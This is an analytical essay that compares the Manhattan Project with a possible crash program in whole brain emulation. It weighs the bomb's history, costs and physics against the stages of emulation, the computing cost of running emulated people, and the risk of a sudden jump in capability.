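# The Manhattan Project as a model for a crash program in brain emulation

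## Brain emulation, crash programs and the Manhattan Project

Whole brain emulation means copying a particular brain into a computer in enough detail that the computer model behaves as the brain did, and for the same reasons. No one has yet done it for any animal. The usual test case, the roundworm *C. elegans*, has only about 300 neurons, and neuroscientists have had a map of their connections for nearly four decades. The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, went from the president's final approval to a working weapon in less than three years. Politicians and scientists still invoke it when they want a hard technical problem solved fast. A state that wanted brain emulation badly enough might also try spending a great deal very quickly under one command. Whether that could work depends on why the Manhattan Project succeeded and whether emulation is the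 same kind of problem.

### What emulation requires

"Emulation" has a narrower meaning than "simulation". *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) takes the distinction from Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). Given the same inputs and starting conditions, a simulation matches a system's outputs but doesn't necessarily reproduce the processes that caused them. An emulation matches the outputs by running the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. The 2025 report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may copy the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

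Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90 percent of the neurons. They treat emulation as a matter of degree, grading models on seven dimensions, including the accuracy of the wiring and the model's capacity to change with experience. A model that meets their minimum standard is only a candidate emulation, and how faithfully it matches the original brain is measured separately.

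Building an emulation takes three capabilities. The first is functional recording, which means measuring the activity of neurons in a living animal. Researchers either insert electrodes, which detect individual electrical spikes from at most a few thousand neurons at once, or make the neurons produce a protein that glows when they are active and film them through a microscope. Filming covers up to about a million neurons in the mouse cortex, but it is too slow to detect single spikes in many types of neuron. Researchers use the recordings to help set the model's parameters and to test the finished model.

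The second capability is mapping structure. After the animal dies, technicians fix its brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, which is called proofreading. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses that join them. The process destroys the brain, and electron microscopes show shapes much better than they show the molecules that help determine how strong a synapse is.

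The third task is running the model. Modelers represent each neuron as a set of equations with adjustable parameters, use the connectome to determine which equations feed into which, and tune the parameters until the model's activity resembles the recordings. They then test the model on recordings they held back, or connect it to a simulated body and observe its behavior. If the model fails, the equations may be wrong, or researchers may not have collected the right data. Researchers may therefore learn only from the model what they should have measured earlier, so the work doesn't run neatly from recording to mapping to modeling.

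A model with as many neurons as a human brain isn't an emulation unless it also reproduces the connections of a real brain. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons describes a 2024 model from Fudan University in China with 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain. It ran on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120th of real speed. But the researchers estimated its wiring from an MRI scan, which was far too coarse to show individual cells, and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of the real number of synapses.

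Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and that the total is probably no more than 5,000 even with neighboring fields included.

### The Manhattan Project in outline

The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of the uranium atom, in December 1938. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine 2009), written for the Congressional Research Service, gives a good short account of what followed. In 1939 some scientists began to warn that Germany might be building an atomic weapon. President Roosevelt gave secret, tentative approval for an American bomb in January 1942, and the Army Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan Engineer District to run the work. Roosevelt gave final approval in December 1942. The United States tested the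 first bomb in New Mexico in July 1945 and dropped bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August.

The bombing of Hiroshima came six years and eight months after the discovery of fission and 32 months after the project's final approval, so any comparison depends on the starting point. The Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* warns against applying the name to the earliest fission research, because that hides a distinct change of direction in late 1942. The work before then was mostly research, and the industrial program that people mean by "a Manhattan Project" came afterward.

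Estimates of the Manhattan Project's cost depend on the end date used. Stine gives $2.2 billion for 1942 to 1946, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars. That is about fifteen times the original estimate of about $148 million, though over a longer period, since the estimate covered only 1942 to 1944. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives $1.89 billion through the end of 1945, using the same official history of the Atomic Energy Commission as Stine, by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson.

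The workforce peaked at about 130,000, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. *Restricted Data* (2013), the blog of the historian Alex Wellerstein, dates the peak to June 1944 and estimates that around 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945. This total is a reconstruction that assumes turnover of about 17 percent a month.

The breakdown of spending through 1945, which Restricted Data also sets out by site, shows what the money bought:

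| Site or item | Main work | Cost (millions of 1945 dollars) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Enriching uranium | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington | Making plutonium | 390 | 21% |
| Special operating materials | Supplies | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing and building the bombs | 74 | 4% |
| Research and development | | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | | 37 | 2% |
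| Heavy water plants | | 27 | 1% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford produced fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosive chain reaction. Together they accounted for about 84 percent of the project's spending. The true share for fissile material is slightly different, because the Oak Ridge figure includes a small laboratory and the heavy water plants were partly for the same purpose. Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory most people associate with the project, accounted for 4 percent. Measured by spending, the Manhattan Project was mainly a construction and manufacturing program.

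### What makes a program a crash program

A crash program spends far more than is efficient in order to finish sooner, and runs steps in parallel that a thriftier project would run in sequence. Suppose engineers have three possible ways to make a substance. Each takes two years to try, each costs the same, and each has an even chance of working. If they try one at a time and stop at the first success, they pay for 1.75 attempts on average and wait three and a half years on average, or six at worst. If they try all three at once, they pay for three attempts and wait two years. The chance that at least one method works is seven in eight either way, so the crash program pays for 1.25 extra attempts on average to finish a year and a half sooner.

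The Manhattan Project did this on an enormous scale. It pursued both uranium and plutonium because, as Stine puts it, nobody was sure how effective production would be. Within the uranium effort, the $512 million K-25 plant separated the useful isotope by gaseous diffusion, and the $478 million Y-12 plant did so with electromagnets. But this approach requires understanding the alternatives well enough to start on all of them. If no one can design the second method until the first has produced a result, extra money won't make up for the time spent waiting.

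Ordinary large science projects can be as ambitious as a crash program and cost more. The Human Genome Project had a clear goal and took 13 years. Stine's comparison of the Manhattan Project with the Apollo moon program and federal energy research separates total spending from concentration. In 2008 dollars, the government spent $118 billion on energy technology over 35 fiscal years, against $22 billion on the Manhattan Project over five. From 1975 to 1980, energy research even averaged more per year, about $7 billion against about $4 billion for the Manhattan Project. The bomb took a larger share of a smaller economy, 0.4 percent of GDP in its peak year against 0.1 percent for energy. (Stine places that peak in 1946 and Brookings in 1944, so the percentage is approximate.) The energy program also differed in having several goals that sometimes conflicted and no defined end point.

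### Who has proposed one for emulation

There seems to be no government proposal for a crash program to emulate a human brain. The closest American program is probably MICrONS, on which the research agency of the US intelligence services spent $100 million. Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"* reports that MICrONS aimed to reverse-engineer one cubic millimeter of brain and learn what computations it performs. That is a tiny fraction of a brain, and the purpose was to develop better algorithms. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023, was closer in subject, but it was a consortium of many institutes working to a ten-year plan.

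The idea comes instead from researchers and founders, who tend to speak of moonshots or sprints. The online dialogue *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses a proposal by David Dalrymple, a computer scientist known as davidad. Its motive is AI safety. Besides slowing AI down or making safety researchers more productive, a third option might be to emulate the researchers and run them faster. The startup Eon, in *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*, promises an "engineering sprint mentality" in contrast to a research program lasting decades. This is a pitch on the company's own website, so it is weak evidence about how long the work would take.

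Isaak Freeman, who co-wrote the 2025 report on emulation, is more cautious about time. According to Machine Heart's *Can We Outsmart AI by Uploading Our Minds?*, he thinks the effort would have to resemble the Human Genome Project or Apollo, and would take 10 to 25 years and cost $5 billion to $50 billion. That cost is in the range of the Manhattan Project's, but the schedule is several times longer, so even at the optimistic end this would be a large science project more than a crash program. Schons wants to industrialize the whole process, and the report he co-wrote recommends startups and focused research organizations (teams set up to build a particular tool or dataset) with reliable long-term funding.

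*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, discusses speed most directly. It quotes Schons's rough forecast of a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about a billion dollars and a first human emulation by the late 2040s for tens of billions, with error bars of 20 to 50 years on the human date. The memo itself argues that spending on the scale of today's AI industry would bring these dates meaningfully forward, but that nobody is likely to spend so much before AGI, meaning AI as good as or better than humans across all cognitive tasks.

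### How to test the analogy

The argument for a Manhattan Project for emulation is a standard argument by analogy. One case had a certain outcome, a second case shares some of its features, so the second would probably have a similar outcome. The philosopher Paul Bartha explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) why counting similarities isn't enough. "Has the same color as", applied to swans, follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same color often flock together, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do so, because the shared logical rules have nothing to do with flocking.

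Bartha proposes two conditions. The shared features must be clearly connected to the outcome in the first case, and there must be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the second, with no known difference that would break it. The connection needn't be causal. Benjamin Franklin listed properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity, and reasonably guessed from them that pointed rods would attract lightning. But anyone who recommends copying a program claims that organizing the work this way will bring about the result, so here the connection must be causal. The Manhattan Project supports a conclusion about emulation only if the features the two share are the ones that produced the bomb. If an emulation program also had a secret desert laboratory and a general in charge, those similarities would matter only if secrecy and military leadership were part of why the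 bomb project succeeded. A single missing feature could defeat the comparison if the bomb depended on it.

An analogy can show that an idea deserves investigation without showing that it would probably succeed. Justifying tens of billions of dollars in spending requires showing that success is probable.

Because there was only one Manhattan Project, it is hard to tell which of its features made it succeed, though comparing it with other programs helps a little. Apart from funding, Stine considers three features that might explain success: a perceived threat, a clear goal, and a government that was itself the customer. The bomb and the moon landing had all three, while energy research had a diffuse threat, several goals and private buyers. Members of Congress nevertheless introduced a New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence in 2009, with seven separate technical goals, and the House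 voted down an amendment containing it by 256 to 172. Stine's comparison suggests that money was not sufficient, but it can't show which of the other features mattered most, because it covers only three programs and the features nearly always appear together.

For emulation, four features need testing:

- The product. The Manhattan Project sought one kind of weapon, and a test could show whether it worked.
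- The state of the science. Physicists already knew a good deal about fission before the heavy spending began in late 1942.
- What money could speed up. Most of the budget went to plants, which a government can build in parallel.
- The war. It supplied an enemy to race against, and made the expense and the secrecy acceptable.

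## A single decisive weapon and a capability that grows by steps

Finishing a project early is worth a lot of extra money only if the product is worth a lot to whoever has it first. The Manhattan Project's product was a weapon that no other country had. Call a product a decisive artifact if it passes four tests:

- Nothing short of it is useful, so a project that gets most of the way has gained almost nothing.
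- One trial shows that it works.
- A few units are enough for the owner's purpose.
- Rivals can't soon match it or find a defense against it.

Each test helps show whether a crash program is worth its extra cost. If unfinished versions are useful, buyers will pay for them along the way and the work can go at an efficient pace. If no single trial can show whether the product works, engineers have to wait for evidence however much they spend. An owner who needs thousands of units will take a long time to build them after the first success, which gives rivals time to catch up. If rivals can match the product within months, being first is hardly worth paying for.

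### The atomic bomb

An almost finished atomic bomb had no military use in 1945, because uranium or plutonium explodes only when enough of it comes together quickly. Below that amount, called the critical mass, the chain reaction dies out. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, and a quarter as much in the same casing would have produced no nuclear explosion.

A single test in New Mexico, on July 16, 1945, also showed within seconds that the plutonium design worked. The designers trusted the simpler uranium design so much that they never tested it before Hiroshima.

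It is harder to say whether a few bombs were enough to end the war. The United States used two in August 1945 and expected to have a third ready about a week after the second. Its stockpile stayed tiny for years, with parts for about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about thirteen a year later. Japan announced its surrender on August 15, nine days after Hiroshima, but historians disagree about how much the bombs contributed. Henry Stimson, the wartime secretary of war, argued in 1947 that they ended the war and made an invasion unnecessary. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, in *Racing the Enemy* (2005), gives more weight to the Soviet declaration of war on August 8, because Japan's leaders had hoped that Moscow would mediate a settlement. Sadao Asada and Richard Frank give more weight to the bombs, citing evidence that the emperor wanted to end the war after Hiroshima but before the Soviet attack.

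The emperor's words support both sides of the debate over why Japan surrendered. His broadcast to the public mentioned a cruel new bomb, while his message to the armed forces two days later cited the Soviet entry into the war and did not mention the bomb. The atomic bombings and the Soviet entry came within days of each other, when Japan was already losing and American bombers had been burning its cities for months. Japan's surrender therefore doesn't prove that two bombs could have ended a war by themselves.

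The American monopoly lasted just over four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, using a design that spies had helped it copy from the American plutonium bomb. In July 1949 the CIA had still thought 1953 was the most likely date. Nobody had a good defense against the bomb, but the monopoly didn't let the United States dictate terms. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin for almost a year while only the United States had nuclear weapons.

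The bomb therefore clearly passes the tests on partial products and trials. It passes the other two with qualifications, since its effect on the surrender is disputed and its lead was temporary.

### The stages of emulation

Emulation would probably arrive in stages. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend working first on the worm, the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly, to find out which biological details matter before anyone pays for a mammal. They expect that validated emulations of small animals would also help to justify the larger investment. A plausible sequence, with a use for each stage, looks like this:

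| Stage | What it could be good for |
|---|---|
| Worm, about 300 neurons | Finding out which details a model needs |
| Fly, about 140,000 neurons | Experiments on a complete brain that controls complex behavior |
| Mouse, about 70 million neurons | Testing treatments for brain disorders, and rehearsing the human procedure |
| Generic human that can't learn | Research on perception, speech and anesthesia |
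| Specific person who can learn | Skilled work |

No one has completed the first stage, though partial models of the worm and fly reproduce some behavior. If someone did, the result would be useful even if the program went no further. MICrONS mapped a single cubic millimeter of mouse cortex, which would have made no sense if only a complete brain were worth having. Emulation as a whole therefore fails the test that the bomb passes most clearly, which is whether only the finished product is worth having. A government that stopped after the mouse would still have a useful result.

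The last stage would matter most to a state, because it would supply skilled labor. A human emulation that can't learn might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it would form no new memories, so it couldn't remember its instructions from one meeting to the next. A generic human emulation would also lack any individual's training. The skills of an engineer or a code-breaker come from decades of changes to one brain, and copying that brain is a way to get those skills without repeating the training.

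There is something like a threshold between the last two stages. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) expected that models that were not quite good enough would go mad or attempt suicide because of errors in details such as the hormonal control of emotion. For a state that wants workers, an emulation that breaks down after an hour is about as useful as a bomb that doesn't explode, but the emulation, unlike the bomb, would still be valuable to neuroscientists.

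One trial of an emulation would show much less than the New Mexico test did. A convincing conversation wouldn't prove that the emulation had worked, because a mere simulation could also hold one. Examiners would need to check memories that appear in no record, test whether the emulation could learn something new, and watch for personality changes over weeks or months. A state that only wanted the work done could skip some of this, since it wouldn't need to know whether the emulation was really the same person. But the emulation would have to be willing. In the 2012 talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson said that if you ask an emulation to do a job, "maybe it'll do a job for you if you give it enough reason to".

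### Why an emulation might still be decisive

One emulated engineer would be no more useful to a state than one human engineer. The best reason to think that emulation could still be decisive is that a working emulation is software, which can be copied without another scan. By contrast, every additional atomic bomb needed its own fissile material, and most of the Manhattan Project's money went to plants that produced it. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson imagines training one emulation to do a job and copying it a million times, which gives its owner "an army of workers".

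In a 2012 talk, Hanson explained why brain emulation would change an economy. Factories can make machines quickly, but people take years to raise and train, and giving each worker a thousand machines instead of five hundred hardly raises output. If factories could also make substitutes for workers, Hanson thinks the economy could double every month or even faster, compared with about every fifteen years now. The first state to do this might outgrow its rivals before they understood what had happened.

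The jump could also come without much warning. A participant in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), argues that emulation is unusual because its makers would in effect be stealing a technology they hadn't designed. If an advanced civilization had locked its machines in a nearby vault, people could spend years getting better at picking locks with nothing to show for it, then suddenly get everything inside. Another participant offers the nuclear bomb as a precedent for an abrupt jump, since it was far more powerful than any earlier bomb even though people had worked on bombs for centuries.

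According to Hanson, the size of the jump would depend on which of three technologies arrives last: fast parallel computers, brain scanning in fine spatial and chemical detail, or good enough models of every type of brain cell. In Sandberg's similar statistical model of the timing, emulation can't arrive until computing power, scanning and a project with enough money are all in place. The slowest requirement sets the earliest possible date, and the others may have been ready for years by then.

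If computing arrives last, researchers can build an emulation before they can afford to run it at a useful speed. The price then falls at a rate that everyone can watch, and the change is gradual. If modeling arrives last, computers may have become very cheap by then, and the owner of the first working models can run many copies at once. Hanson considers this case in his 1994 paper and predicts a "sharp transition". If scanning arrives last, the first copies are also cheap to run, but rivals can measure how much tissue a laboratory scans per year and estimate when it will be ready for a human brain. The number of emulations would still jump, but with much less surprise.

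Suppose that the price of computing halves every *h* years, and that the models arrive *s* years after a given budget could first have run one emulation. The same budget then runs 2^(s/h) copies on the first day. With a halving time of two and a half years and a wait of ten years, that is 16 copies, compared with one if there were no wait.

Present evidence suggests that modeling will come last, which would make a sudden jump in capability more likely. The Fudan simulation has already run as many simplified neurons as a human brain has, though slowly. Nobody yet knows which equations would make even a worm's neurons behave as they do in the animal.

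In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that whether such a jump gives one project a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to prevail over all rivals, depends on how its head start compares with the time the change takes. If the leader goes from parity to overwhelming superiority in a few days, a head start of a few months is enough. If the change takes decades, several projects will be going through it at once and none is likely to dominate. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) reports Hanson's view that the transition to an emulation economy would last less than a decade. The Soviet Union caught up with the United States on the fission bomb in four years. With a head start of that length, one project would be more likely to dominate if the transition took two years than if it took nine.

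*Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (Shulman, 2008) describes how a head start might grow by itself. It considers a project that alone knows how to make emulations that do a job more cheaply than hired people. The project can rent computers, run emulated engineers on them, and use those engineers to make emulations cheaper still, while competitors have to pay human researchers. It would do better to keep its design secret and go on improving it than to sell it. The economist James Miller objected that a competitor with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed, so the leader would have no financial advantage. Carl Shulman replied that lenders would have to trust that contracts still held and that no government would seize the firm. He also thought it absurd to expect governments knowingly to leave such a firm in private hands. If he is right, the question of a crash program would come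 up even if no state had started the work.

### What it costs to run one person

Shulman's argument depends on emulations being cheaper than people, and Hanson's on having enough computers for the copies. The 2026 memo that weighed AI-scale spending on emulation gives figures for checking both. It estimates that one emulated person running at normal human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip), with a central estimate of 20,000.

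The number of chips depends mainly on memory. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and for each one the computer has to store its strength, its recent activity and the neuron it connects to. At about 20 bytes per synapse, that is 3.4 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so storing all the data takes about 42,500 chips, which is the top of the range. The central figure applies if modelers can drop enough of the weakest synapses to reach about 2 petabytes, or 25,000 chips, which the memo rounds to 20,000. The low figure applies if they can drop even more. Nobody has tested whether a biologically detailed model would still work after that.

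All three figures also assume a program that updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it. The simplest program would update every synapse 10,000 times a second, although a typical neuron fires only about once a second, and moving that much data would take between 400,000 and a million chips for one person. Updating only on signals avoids nearly all of this data movement, but the published speed tests cover networks small enough for a single chip, and the overhead of passing signals among thousands of chips is uncertain. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise name memory and the connections between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks for mammalian brains. Michael Andregg of the hardware company Fathom Radiant was more optimistic in his talk at the Foresight Institute workshop. He suggested that the task might be easier than people assume if a model of the brain's circuits is enough, and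 he expected the requirements to fall over the next five to ten years.

Take a cluster of a million H100-equivalents, and a rental price of $2 per chip per hour:

| Chips per person | People the cluster can run | Cost per hour of one person |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | $20,000 |
| 20,000 | 50 | $40,000 |
| 40,000 | 25 | $80,000 |

At the central figure, a million chips emulate 50 people. The chips cost $2 million an hour, or about $17.5 billion a year, which is not far below the cost of the Manhattan Project in 2008 dollars. If the 50 worked all 168 hours of the week, they would work as many hours as 210 people on forty-hour weeks. For the same money, a state could hire about 44,000 experts at $200 an hour.

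The cluster could probably run them faster, because memory sets the number of chips and the processors have capacity to spare. The memo estimates that the same 20,000 chips could reach about five times human speed. That would cut the price of an hour of the person's own time to $8,000 and raise the workforce to the equivalent of 1,050 people. Going much faster would be difficult because the model advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and all the chips have to finish one step before any can begin the next. At a hundred times human speed they would have one microsecond per step, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return. Hanson assumed that cost would rise roughly in proportion to speed up to ten million times human speed. That might hold for machines built for the purpose, but not for clusters like today's.

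On these figures the first emulation wouldn't set off the feedback Shulman describes, since the emulated engineers would cost 40 to 200 times as much as human ones. If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, it would take about 13 years to close the smaller gap and 19 to close the larger. Memory could take longer if its price falls more slowly than the price of processing.

Hanson's sharp transition happens only if the models take so long to develop that computers become cheap first. A crash program tries to shorten that development time. If it succeeded soon, computing cheap enough to replace workers would be the last technology to arrive, and the transition would be gradual. The state would have paid extra for the earliest and most expensive version, and its rivals would have a decade or more to respond.

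Miller expected something similar in 2008. In a post in the same exchange, he imagined a group renting $300 million of computing time for a thousand hours to prove that it had made an emulation. At $40,000 an hour, the same demonstration would now cost $40 million, which many governments and companies could afford. Miller thought the first emulation would be slow and extremely expensive but would convince everyone that cheap ones were coming, and that governments would then devote trillions to Manhattan Projects of their own. In that scenario, the first emulation resembles the discovery of fission more than the bomb, because the huge state programs come after it. Hanson disputed even this, replying that there need not be a race to win.

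The economics could improve greatly if a single weapons designer were far better than everyone else. Fifty copies of that designer, working at five times human speed, might be worth $17.5 billion a year, because the state couldn't hire a second such designer at any price. Hanson noted in 1994 that copies of one person would think alike, which is a drawback in creative work, so fifty copies would probably contribute less than fifty different people of the same ability.

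The other is compression. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10^15 operations per second would probably be enough to match the human brain's abilities. If engineers could shrink an emulation to that size, one person would need about 15 H100s and cost $30 an hour, and the million-chip cluster would run about 67,000 people. That workforce would be on the scale of the Manhattan Project's, and the case for a decisive artifact would look much stronger. But no one knows how to shrink an emulation that far. The usual method trains a smaller network to imitate the larger one, which may work for a few seconds of behavior but is much more doubtful for months of learning and memory. The result might also be only a simulation of the person, and it would have to compete with other software. At the Foresight workshop, Jacob Cannell of the computing company Vast.ai argued that emulation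 makes economic sense only if its total cost is no higher than that of AGI.

Easy copying would also help a rival. A 3.4-petabyte emulation would fit on a little over a hundred 30-terabyte hard drives, or could be sent over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about a month. Soviet spies stole the design of the plutonium bomb, but the Soviet Union still needed years to build reactors and make plutonium. Someone who stole an emulation would need only enough chips to run it. Hanson worried in 1994 that pirates who stole one copy of a person might make millions more and torture them into working as slaves.

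Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that the best policy depends on whether anyone can secure the computers that run emulations. Developing the technology openly seems safer if someone can, but may be more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They tentatively lean toward openness. A state hoping for a monopoly also needs secure computers, because a single successful theft could end its lead in a month.

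## What physicists knew before the fission bomb and the hydrogen bomb

Brain emulation would arrive most like a bomb if cheap computers came first and working models last, but then the last obstacle would be scientific. The Manhattan Project also faced scientific obstacles, although a common view is that physicists had settled the science before the big money arrived. That was roughly true by the end of 1942, but in 1940 American scientists were still thinking about a kind of bomb that couldn't work, and in 1944 a discovery about plutonium forced the project to reorganize its weapons laboratory. The hydrogen bomb is a good comparison because the American government ordered it from the same laboratory before anyone had a workable idea for it.

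### How the bomb became credible, 1934 to 1941

Enrico Fermi's group in Rome split uranium atoms in 1934 without realizing it. They thought they had made new, heavier elements, and no one proved otherwise for four years. A government that ordered an atomic bomb in 1936 would have had no known reaction to base it on. After Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw independently, within about a week, that it might start a chain reaction (Ord, 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*). By April 1939 Joliot-Curie's team in Paris had published a measurement showing that each fission released enough neutrons to keep a chain reaction going.

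When a neutron splits a nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons, which split more nuclei. If each fission causes exactly two more, one fission leads to two, then four, then eight, and after *n* steps to 2^n. A kilogram of uranium-235 contains about 2.6 × 10^24 nuclei, or roughly 2^81, so about 80 doublings are enough to split nearly all of them. With fast neutrons, each step takes roughly a hundredth of a microsecond, so the whole process takes less than a microsecond. Ten doublings before the end, only about a thousandth of the nuclei have split. Nearly all the energy therefore comes in the last few steps, if the metal hasn't already blown apart.

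American physicists were slow to recognize that a bomb needs fast neutrons. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily, so physicists thought of using them, but each step of a slow-neutron reaction takes so much longer that the metal flies apart early and the bomb fizzles. Ord reports that the American program went two years without considering fast neutrons. As late as May 1941, the National Academy of Sciences committee that reviewed the work discussed bombs only in connection with slow neutrons.

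In early 1940, two refugee physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, considered what fast neutrons would do in nearly pure uranium-235 and estimated that a pound or two would be enough for a bomb. (A French estimate the year before had put the critical mass at 44 tons.) Their figure was much too low, but it led the British government to set up the MAUD committee, which concluded in July 1941 that about ten kilograms would make a bomb. Its report reached Washington that summer and changed American minds. In November the National Academy committee agreed that a fast-neutron bomb would work, calling this "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be".

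The committee still put the mass of uranium-235 needed for a bomb between 2 and 100 kilograms. It attributed this wide range chiefly to a poor measurement of one constant, which describes how fast neutrons interact with uranium-235. The critical mass varies roughly with the inverse cube of such constants, so a fiftyfold range in the mass reflects less than a fourfold uncertainty in the measurement. Physicists knew they needed to measure this constant more accurately, and they knew how to do it.

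### What the estimates of 1941 got right

The estimates from 1941 offer a direct test of how settled the science was. Ord compares the MAUD committee's figures with what happened:

| Quantity | Estimate in 1941 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium in one bomb | 10 kg | 64 kg |
| Explosive yield | 3,600 tons of TNT | about 13,000 tons |
| Cost of the uranium plant | $20 million | at least $870 million |
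| Operating cost per bomb | $1.4 million | about $97 million |

The physical estimates were wrong by factors of about six and four, though the error in the uranium estimate is smaller if one allows for the Hiroshima bomb containing more uranium than it needed. The cost estimates were wrong by factors of more than 40 and about 70. The National Academy committee was more accurate about time. It guessed that an all-out effort could produce bombs in significant quantity within three or four years, and the first two fell on Japan three years and nine months later. By the end of 1941, physicists could predict fairly well what a bomb would do, but nobody could say what it would cost to make the material.

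Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, wrote the official account that the government released in August 1945, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. According to the report, by the end of 1941 physicists almost completely understood the theory of the slow-neutron chain reaction, and their doubts concerned numerical constants and technology. But they had not yet produced a chain reaction, separated any appreciable amount of uranium-235, or made more than minute amounts of plutonium.

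### A number that showed how close they were

Plutonium offered a way to make a bomb without separating uranium isotopes. Physicists at Berkeley had found that uranium-238, the common isotope, turns into plutonium after it absorbs a neutron, and that plutonium undergoes fission more readily than uranium-235. A reactor, then called a pile, could therefore make bomb material from ordinary uranium if it could sustain a chain reaction. Whether it could depended on the multiplication factor *k*, the number of new neutrons that fission produces for each neutron already present. If *k* is 1.05, a hundred neutrons become two hundred after about 14 steps, but if it is 0.99, the reaction dies out.

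Fermi, by then at Columbia University, could measure *k* without building a full reactor. His group stacked graphite and uranium oxide into a cube about eight feet on each side, far too small to sustain a reaction, and put a neutron source near the bottom. They counted the neutrons at various points and compared the counts with those from graphite alone. From the difference they could calculate what *k* would be in a pile so large that no neutrons escaped, and in the fall of 1941 they got about 0.87. At that value, a hundred neutrons fall to about fifty after five steps and to one after 33.

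Smyth reports that everyone agreed purer materials and a better arrangement would raise *k*, the neutron multiplication factor, but nobody was certain they would raise it above 1. This question was central to the project, and it was still open only a year before the heavy spending. But Fermi's group got a new value of *k* with each improvement, so they could see whether they were getting closer. By the summer of 1942, better graphite and uranium had brought the estimate just over 1.

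On December 2, 1942, in a court under the stands of a Chicago football field, Fermi's full-sized pile sustained a chain reaction at a power of half a watt. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), a history published by the Department of Energy, reports that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had told the chemical company DuPont to begin design and construction the day before. DuPont's managers had recently observed that nobody yet knew whether the reaction would work, and they rated the chance of mass-producing plutonium by 1945 as low. Groves therefore committed to construction before the reaction was proven, though only by a day and with a steadily improving measurement to support his decision.

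An error in one of these measurements could delay a project by years. Ord writes that British and German scientists both measured graphite incorrectly, perhaps because their samples were impure, and rejected it for reactors. The Americans later corrected the British, but the Germans never found their mistake and depended on heavy water, which was much harder to get.

### Several ways to make the same material

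Separating uranium isotopes was the largest known problem. Uranium-235 makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so physicists could separate it only by using a mass difference of little more than 1 percent. A mass spectrometer does this by bending a beam of charged atoms with a magnet so that the lighter ones land in a different place. According to Gosling, a single spectrometer would have needed 27,000 years to separate one gram with the equipment of 1940. By December 1941, Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley could collect a microgram an hour, or about one gram every 114 years. The solution was to improve the machine and then build a great many of them.

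The other methods were similar. Laboratory experiments had shown that gas diffusing through a porous barrier comes out slightly richer in uranium-235, by about as much as theory predicted. From this, engineers could calculate that a plant separating a kilogram a day would need about 5,000 stages and many acres of barrier. They estimated that a plant using centrifuges, which spin the gas, would need 22,000 machines. Nobody knew how to make a good enough barrier or a centrifuge that would run reliably, but the engineers knew what each plant had to do.

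In May 1942 James Conant, the chemist who supervised the uranium work for the government, counted five routes to bomb material, consisting of three ways of separating uranium and two kinds of reactor for making plutonium. He considered them about equally likely to succeed and thought dropping any one might cause a serious delay. Taking all five to production would commit the country to spending about $500 million. The program's leaders, who counted the two reactors as one method, recommended building pilot plants and planning full production for all four methods. In June Conant and his superior, Vannevar Bush, told the president's advisers that relying on a single method was unsafe.

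In November 1942 the committee in charge dropped the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing from vibration, and took the other three methods of making bomb material to full scale without the usual pilot plants. DuPont did later build a small reactor at Oak Ridge before the large ones at Hanford. Skipping pilot plants meant that engineers had to find the faults in the full-scale plants. When the electromagnetic plant started up in late 1943, its vacuum tanks leaked and its magnet coils shorted out, and Groves shut down the first unit. The diffusion plant still had no usable barrier at the beginning of 1944.

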